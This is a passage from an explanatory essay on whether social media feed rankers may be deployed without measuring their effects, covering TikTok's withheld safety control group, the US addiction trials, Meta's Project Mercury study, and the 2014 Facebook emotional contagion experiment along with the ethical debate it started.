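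It is also uncertain whether the proposed remedy would work. Viewing time is a poor guide to what people want when they can't look away from something that upsets them. But YouTube adopted watch time in 2012 because clicks were worse, and by one estimate only 1% or 2% of people use the controls over their feeds. Without viewing time, TikTok might have to rely on likes and comments, which are also flawed. The demand for regular testing may be the most useful part, if the tests cover how users feel as well as what they watch.

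Officials said the investigation had inspired part of the KIDS Act, a law the Commission proposed in September 2026. The Act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Its effect would depend largely on how regulators interpreted "solely", because a feed that also used the answers to one survey question might comply.

### The control group TikTok already had

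TikTok has been able to measure what dispersion does for people. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported on a confidential internal review of the account of Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) reports that Nasca belonged to a control group of about 10% of users who did not get the changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the group contained 15 million Americans and that TikTok kept it to measure the effect on engagement.

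The review found that Nasca had viewed more than 7,500 videos in two weeks. Of these, 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggle, and 10% broke TikTok's rules on normalising suicide or self-harm. The videos that broke the rules should not have been on the platform, so this feed was missing another safeguard besides dispersion.

One person's history can't show whether the videos contributed to the death or whether dispersion would have prevented it. Comparing the groups could have shown whether dispersion made people feel better on average. If one person in a thousand from the control group had answered a survey about mood, TikTok would have had 15,000 answers. With as many from users who had the safeguard, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations. The survey would have cost little, though one that small would have provided little information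 about rare outcomes such as suicide.

Two US senators asked TikTok in August to publish the full review and explain why the control group included minors. (The next section takes up whether companies may run such tests.)

### The American trials

American courts decide whether a company's design harmed particular people. Hundreds of cases are in progress, and federal courts have combined many of them into one proceeding in California. The plaintiffs there include families, school districts and more than 40 state attorneys general. California's state courts have grouped similar claims. The plaintiffs allege that Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube built features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and engagement-based recommendations to promote compulsive use, and that minors lost sleep, became depressed or harmed themselves as a result.

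Snap and TikTok settled the first of the state cases against them just before trial in January 2026. A Los Angeles jury later found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. In June the judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July, with its arguments to follow (Jamaica Gleaner, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube is also challenging the verdict (So, *YouTube, Meta challenge jury on social media addiction verdict*, 2026).

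Four state attorneys general took Meta to trial in August, accusing it of deliberately making its products addictive to minors. TikTok settled with Alabama. European officials told Martin that their case dealt with the recommender in more depth than that settlement did.

The Los Angeles verdict concerned one person. In a civil case, the jury decides whether a claim is more likely true than not, and studies of average effects can't settle that for an individual when the effects are small. In an earlier example, raising everyone's anxiety by 0.05 SD increased the share of people above a clinical threshold from 2.28% to 2.56%. About 11% of the people above the threshold would be there because of the platform (0.28 ÷ 2.56), so on that evidence alone, any one of them would probably lose in court.

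A jury therefore has to rely on the plaintiff's own history and on what the company knew and did. Its verdict could be right about this woman even if the average user is unharmed. Even a thousand such verdicts would not establish the average effect, because the people who sue are those who believe they were badly harmed.

### Project Mercury

The lawsuits have also forced companies to hand over internal research. In November 2025, a filing by school districts described a Meta study called Project Mercury. According to Morris, in *Allegations against Meta*, the study began in 2019 and was meant to explore how apps affect polarisation, news habits, well-being and daily social interactions.

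In 2020 Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. People who stopped using Facebook for a week "reported lower feelings of depression ...", according to an internal document quoted in The National's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (2025). Meta did not publish the result and called off further work.

The school districts say Meta stopped the study because it disliked the results. They cite a researcher who wrote privately that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", and another employee who compared suppressing the findings to the behaviour of the tobacco industry. Internally, Meta attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about social media, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media's Mental Health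 Impact*. Publicly, Meta says it stopped because the study's methods were flawed, as HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reports.

Meta's objection has some force, since people who have read for years that Facebook is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. But Meta could have tested this by asking people beforehand whether they thought Facebook was bad for them, then checking whether only those who did reported an improvement. It could also have changed the feed without telling people how, since many participants in later ranking experiments did not notice any difference. The filing alleges that Meta ran no better study.

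The independent deactivation trials make the result more believable because they also found small improvements in mood. But participants' expectations could have influenced those trials too, so the agreement between the studies doesn't rule out that explanation. The internal quotation gives only the direction of the effects, not their size or the number of participants, so outsiders can't tell whether Meta found a large effect or one close to the 0.06 SD that academics measured the same year.

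### What Meta told Congress

The school districts also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. According to the Reuters passage in Information for Practice's *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege*, Meta told Congress it could not measure whether its products harmed teenage girls.

The quoted results from Project Mercury are about people who stopped using Facebook. They include no separate figure for teenage girls and can't isolate the ranker's effect from that of the rest of the platform, so they don't show that Meta had measured the harm it was asked about. Saying that it had not measured the effect on teenage girls might have been defensible, but saying that it could not is much harder to defend, because the study shows that Meta knew how to design this kind of research.

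All the documents need the same careful reading as the Facebook papers leaked in 2021. Plaintiffs' lawyers chose which passages to quote, and the fuller context may help or hurt Meta. An employee's unhappy message is evidence of what that employee believed.

### Counts of harmful use

Companies have measured users' behaviour in far more detail than their EU reports suggest. Chapman and Steinberg found that Meta and TikTok had each classified millions of American minors as showing "objectively harmful usage" or "problematic use". The companies also tracked compulsive use, late-night use and unwanted contact from adults.

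Those counts of heavy or compulsive users don't measure harm, because they don't show how many of these users would sleep better on a different feed. Some would stay up with another app, and some may use the platform heavily because they were already unhappy. The counts do show that the companies could identify the people a study of harm should have followed.

The evidence on safety tools is easier to interpret. Often fewer than 2% of minors used tools such as screen-time limits and parental controls. Meta correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional reminder to take a break. TikTok's leadership at first would not accept new screen-time tools that reduced use by more than 5%.

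A tool with so few users would rarely reach that limit. If 2% of minors used it and halved their time on the app, total use by minors would fall by 1%. If the limit applied to total use, it would block only tools that were both popular and effective. Yet Meta and TikTok list such tools as safeguards in their EU reports without giving the adoption figures and test results a regulator would need to judge them.

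### Unmeasured, unpublished or disputed

These cases involve different kinds of ignorance, which call for different remedies.

| Question | What is known | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Do runs of similar videos on TikTok worsen viewers' mental health? | No measurement is public | An experiment that surveys people with and without dispersion |
| How much did a week off Facebook change mood in Project Mercury? | Meta measured it and did not publish it | Release of the data and methods |
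| Did those people feel better because they left, or because they expected to? | The result is known but its meaning is disputed | A study that measures expectations beforehand or hides the change from participants |

If TikTok never ran the survey, more disclosure would not help answer the first question. Meta may still have the data to answer the second, so a new experiment would be a slow way to do it. The companies' lawyers and critics cannot settle the third by arguing about the existing study.

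Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has failed to measure an effect or has measured it and not published the result. Before the school districts' filing, an outsider could not have known that Project Mercury had produced a result, and TikTok may have surveys of its own that no court has yet made public. Chapman and Steinberg want companies to disclose the internal metrics and tests they use to judge risks and safeguards. That would help, but a company could still leave out a study it stopped early. Drug companies have to register many of their trials before they have results, and a similar rule for platforms would at least show regulators which questions a company had asked.

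## May such systems be deployed without knowing? The Facebook emotion experiment and after

For one week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from hundreds of thousands of people who did not know they were in an experiment. The results came out in June 2014 and caused an outcry over whether a company may experiment on its users without asking. The outcry also raised the larger question of whether a company may use a ranker on a billion people without finding out what it does to them.

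### One week of altered feeds

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word from a standard list. For some users, Facebook left each positive post out of the feed with a probability between 10% and 90%, which varied by user. For others, it did the same with negative posts. Each group had its own control group, which lost a comparable share of posts at random. Hidden posts stayed on friends' own pages and could appear the next time the user loaded the feed.

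Kramer and colleagues then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote.

| Change compared with control group | Fewer positive posts in feed | Fewer negative posts in feed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive words as a share of all words | −0.1 percentage points | +0.06 percentage points |
| Negative words as a share of all words | +0.04 percentage points | −0.07 percentage points |
| Total words written | −3.3% | −0.3% |

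A fall of 0.1 percentage points is one fewer positive word per thousand. The effects on emotional words ranged from 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations. Kramer and colleagues argued that even the smallest effect mattered at Facebook's scale, where it would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day. But word counts are a weak guide to mood. When their friends write more soberly, people may do the same without feeling any worse, and a post that said "not happy" would have counted as positive.

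Facebook had not asked these users for permission. The paper said they had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell University, where Guillory and Hancock worked, decided the project fell outside its programme for protecting research subjects because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes.

In July 2014 the journal published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* but did not withdraw the paper. The journal's editor, Verma, noted that the Common Rule, the main US policy on research with human subjects, did not bind a private company. Verma was still concerned that Facebook's practices might not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

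### Meyer's reply

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer thinks much of the criticism rests on a mistake, which *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) calls the "A/B illusion". People are more suspicious when a company randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a product than when it gives everyone a single untested version. Meyer told Nautilus that nobody demanded a federal investigation when Facebook launched its platform, but that people objected "as soon as you randomize people to see essentially the same thing".

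The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The company may give everyone version A, or everyone version B, without asking each user.
2. Nobody has good reason to think that either version is worse for users.
3. In a test, each person gets A or B, so nobody gets anything the company could not have given them anyway.
4. The test therefore wrongs nobody, and it shows which version is better.

About half of the experiment's 689,003 subjects had emotional posts removed from their feeds for one week. A ranker that serves a billion people for a year affects roughly 150,000 times as many person-weeks. If it is wrong to alter people's feeds without knowing the effect on their mood, then launching an untested ranker is the same wrong on a far larger scale.

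Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, looked for the illusion in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wants to prevent deadly infections by reminding doctors of safety precautions. Participants rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Printing the precautions on doctors' badges scored 3.93 and putting up posters 4.35, but randomly assigning patients to one or the other scored only 2.74. Across four of the studies, 18% of people who read about a test complained that nobody had consented or been told. Fewer than 1% said so about an untested policy, although the patients had no more choice.

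*Experimentation Aversion* (Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn, 2019) offers another explanation. Suppose 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. A dessert with dairy is unacceptable to 30%, and so is one with peanuts, but an experiment that hands them out at random is unacceptable to 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. When Dietvorst and colleagues estimated each person's less acceptable policy in seven of the nine scenarios, the experiments scored 3.48 and the less acceptable policies 3.44. *Critical Condition*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers, also found that experiments were no less acceptable than the worst policy they contained.

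Meyer's group replied that people can dislike a test while approving of everything in it (Heck, Chabris and colleagues, 2020, *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*). A later team reproduced the original finding but concluded from six variations that it did not generalise. *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* (Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli, 2023) disputes that conclusion because the variations changed several features of the original studies. People seem to object to some tests of acceptable policies, but it is unclear how common this is.

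None of this settles whether people were wrong to object to Facebook's experiment. The first step of Meyer's argument is doubtful in this case, because many people would have objected if Facebook had announced that it would hide friends' good news from everyone. Meyer could answer that a ranked feed hides most posts anyway. *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers* (Meyer, 2018) points out that many users did not know this, so the experiment looked like a bigger change than it was.

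To be consistent, someone who accepts untested launches should probably accept tests as well, but someone who is sure that the test was wrong could instead conclude that untested launches are wrong too. The choice between these positions depends on what, if anything, justifies a launch.

### Consent, and people who never joined

Asking users to consent to each experiment is impractical. By 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year, and a Facebook user was in about ten at any moment. Meyer suggests asking once, in a separate research agreement with a short quiz to check that people understand it. That would be much better than terms of service that hardly anyone reads, but agreement means little if the platform has no real competitor.

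Consent is harder still when the technology itself is the experiment. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), the philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that introducing any technology people have little experience with is a social experiment. Individual consent can't justify it, because nobody can identify everyone it will affect, each of those people would have a veto however large the benefits, and the information they would need to decide does not exist yet.

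Van de Poel instead derives 16 conditions from the principles of medical ethics. They include approval by a democratically legitimate body, a say for the people affected, and the option to withdraw.

People cannot easily withdraw from the effects of a social network. The American students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok could not get the same result by deleting the app themselves, because they would still live among people who use it.

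People who never joined a platform have not even agreed to its terms of service, yet they may be governed by politicians who learned to be uncivil online. This is good reason to doubt that a contract between a company and its users can justify everything the company does. But newspapers and cars also affect people who don't use them, and few people think each of those people should have a veto.

Effects that spread between people can also be good. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook let users share that they had voted and see how many others had. The experiment produced about 60,000 votes directly and another 280,000 through friends. Effects on outsiders therefore justify public rules, but not a requirement that everyone consent.

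### Precaution and the cost of waiting

Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), a philosophy blog, compares the iPhone with a new cancer drug, which would have needed about a decade of trials before going on sale. A feed needs no trials before release, and anyone who thinks it is harmful has to prove it, usually without the company's data.

Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues made a broad case for precaution in a 2021 paper on the stewardship of collective behaviour. According to its abstract, quoted in MindBlog's *A debate over stewardship of global collective behavior* (2021), natural selection first shaped how information moves through human groups, but communication technology increasingly does so now. Nobody designed the new arrangement to keep societies healthy. Bak-Coleman said in the University of Washington's *Communication technology study of collective behavior must be crisis discipline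 researchers argue* (2021) that people had adopted it without "a theory of what will happen or a coherent strategy for reducing harm". The team wants the study of collective behaviour to become a "crisis discipline" like conservation, in which people often have to act before the evidence is complete.

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), the psychologist Amy Orben and the computer scientist Nathan Matias describe a cycle that delays the evidence. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, companies do too little safety research, so the work falls to independent scientists who lack money and data. Their evidence arrives too slowly for governments to act on it in time, which gives companies even less reason to do the research. By the time a study is finished, the product may also have changed.

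A rule that companies must prove a feed safe before launch would break the cycle, but it has two serious problems. A regulator that licensed feeds could influence which news and opinions reach people, a power that drug regulators don't have. People would also have to wait longer for the benefits of any good system.

An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose a new ranker has a 70% chance of improving users' lives by 2 points a month and a 30% chance of making them worse by 3 points a month. The average gain is 0.5 points a month, so a company might launch it straight away. The table shows the expected total over ten years, assuming that a year of testing reliably reveals whether the ranker helps or harms users.

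| Policy | If harm stops when the company withdraws the ranker | If harm is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and never measure | 60 | 60 |
| Launch with a holdout, and withdraw after a year if harmful | 157 | 60 |
| Test on a few people for a year, then launch only if beneficial | 151 | 151 |

Launching with a holdout is slightly better than waiting if the company can undo the harm, because users get a year of likely benefits, but waiting is much better if it can't. The case for precaution therefore depends heavily on whether the effects are reversible, and the 2023 experiment on X gives some reason to worry that they are not.

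The table is also valid only if the test gives the right answer. In the first section's wellbeing example, the result of a small trial would wrongly support the launch, so waiting a year for it would delay the mistaken launch without preventing it.

### The chronological feed is a choice too

Nobody knows the long-run effects of giving a whole population a chronological feed either, so precaution does not clearly favour one. On Facebook in 2020, the chronological feed contained less abuse than the ranked feed but more material from untrustworthy sources. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argues that today's ranked feeds and chronological ones are not the only options. It points out that chronological order rewards spam, since anyone who posts constantly stays near the top.

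Still, a chronological feed is less experimental than an engagement-optimised one. People can understand how it works and mute an account that posts too much, and it doesn't learn which posts keep a particular person awake. This makes some surprises less likely, which is a reason to offer a chronological feed as an option, but it isn't evidence that everyone would be better off with one.

### Ignorance that a survey could remove

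Some effects of feeds can't yet be discovered, however much a company spends on research. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues explain that the effects on a society depend on its history and on feedback between people, which individual trials don't capture. No company could find out by next year how its feed will affect national politics over a decade.

Other gaps in knowledge would be easy to fill. According to the calculation in the first section, a platform that wants to detect an effect of 0.05 SD on mood needs about 12,600 people to answer a survey, whether it has a million users or a billion. For a platform with a billion users, that is about one user in 80,000. As a platform grows, a small effect matters more and measuring it requires a smaller share of users, so a duty to measure is easiest to defend for the largest platforms.

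These two kinds of ignorance should not excuse the same conduct. If nobody can find out a feed's long-run effects, that is a reason to introduce changes slowly and keep them reversible. It is not by itself a reason to forbid the feed, because the long-run effects of every alternative are also unknown. But a company that could have surveyed its users and chose not to can't fairly defend its feed by saying that nobody has shown it to be harmful.

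A general duty to run more experiments could backfire, however, because companies can use experiments against their customers. Meyer's 2018 chapter describes how a casino company tested whether gamblers would notice if its slot machines kept 7% of their money instead of 5%. The gamblers didn't notice, so the company changed all its machines. A company can use engagement tests on a feed in the same way, so a duty to measure has to specify outcomes that matter to users.

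Measuring harm also creates legal risk, as Meta found when its unpublished deactivation study turned up in court. Unless companies are also penalised for failing to measure it, a cautious lawyer may advise them against measuring it.

### Ways to find out more

Developers could run some checks before launch, such as Carroll and colleagues' method for estimating how a recommender would shift users' preferences. Its estimates had errors in their simulation, so it would be better for flagging possible problems than for certifying that a system is safe.

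Van de Poel recommends introducing a technology gradually, which helps with the control dilemma. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know its effects. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Facebook's spread from college to college was in effect a staged release, and it made the harm to students' mental health measurable. But a staged release is useful only if someone is collecting the right data. The best-known estimate of the harm didn't come out until 2022, and it was possible only because an unrelated health survey had been running during the rollout.

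Releasing a ranker one country at a time would also capture effects that pass between neighbours. The first countries would bear risks for the rest, so it would be unfair to always start where regulators are weakest.

Moehring and colleagues propose rules for after launch. Their working group includes Narayanan, Stray and Iyer, and it recommends that platforms:

- continuously run holdouts of at least 12 months, publish the aggregate results and let an independent auditor check them
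- disclose the data and weights in their rankers, and how they measure long-term value to users
- disclose the measures by which they judge the teams that design the rankers
- offer users a choice of rankers, including at least one designed for long-term value

The third of these may matter more than it seems, because a team judged by engagement has little reason to propose a change that would reduce engagement. The group adds that, for countries outside the United States, platforms should measure and publish the total harm to at-risk groups.

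To run the holdouts, the company would have to keep an old version of its ranker working, and the people in them would miss improvements for a year. A holdout also can't detect harm that falls equally on both groups, and readers would learn little about well-being from its published results if the company recorded only retention.

Review boards can catch some bad experiments before they start. After the outcry in 2014, Facebook strengthened its internal review, which came to include a standing group of five employees for difficult cases. Meyer recommends adding ethicists and ordinary users from outside the company, although management usually has the final say. Copying the Common Rule would leave a large gap, because boards under that rule are not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings. They could approve a careful two-week test of a ranker without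 considering how the ranker would affect a whole country.

Independent researchers can look for problems that a company would prefer not to find, if the company has collected the right data. Orben and Matias also want public registries where people can report harm, as people do with polluted rivers. Such reports can reveal a new danger quickly, but not how common it is, because unharmed people have no reason to write in.

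Their most original proposal is "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. A panel of experts or affected people could set the standard, and it would fall further if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. Testing can show that a remedy doesn't work before anyone imposes it on a whole country, which addresses the worry that weak evidence will lead to bad rules.

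### Experiments on minors

For minors, Moehring and colleagues want the default ranker to serve their long-term interests. A platform that doesn't know enough about those interests would have to give minors a feed that isn't personalised. This would put the burden of proof on the company and give it a commercial reason to do the research. But a feed of whatever is popular has not been shown to be good for children either, and finding out would require a trial involving children.

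TikTok's control group, which reportedly left some minors without protection against repeated exposure to harmful subjects, shows how such a trial can go wrong. Meyer's argument is a partial defence, since no user had the protection before TikTok built it, and the company couldn't know whether it worked without a comparison. But the argument applies only if nobody has good reason to think one group will be worse off, and TikTok presumably built the protection because it thought repeated exposure was dangerous. TikTok also reportedly kept the group to measure engagement, and if so, it exposed teenagers to a risk to answer a question of little use to them.

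Leaving minors out of all experiments would not solve the problem. Every default and ban would then be imposed on all minors untested, based on evidence from adults. The codes of medical ethics that van de Poel reviews allow research on vulnerable people if they have extra protection and stand to benefit.

A trial of a feed could meet that standard if it measured sleep and mood, enrolled thousands of teenagers instead of millions, and stopped early if one group did clearly worse. Asking parents for permission would make it more acceptable, but the families who agreed might be unusually attentive. The researchers should also remove any teenager whose viewing suggests immediate danger, even though this would limit what they learn about the children they are most worried about.
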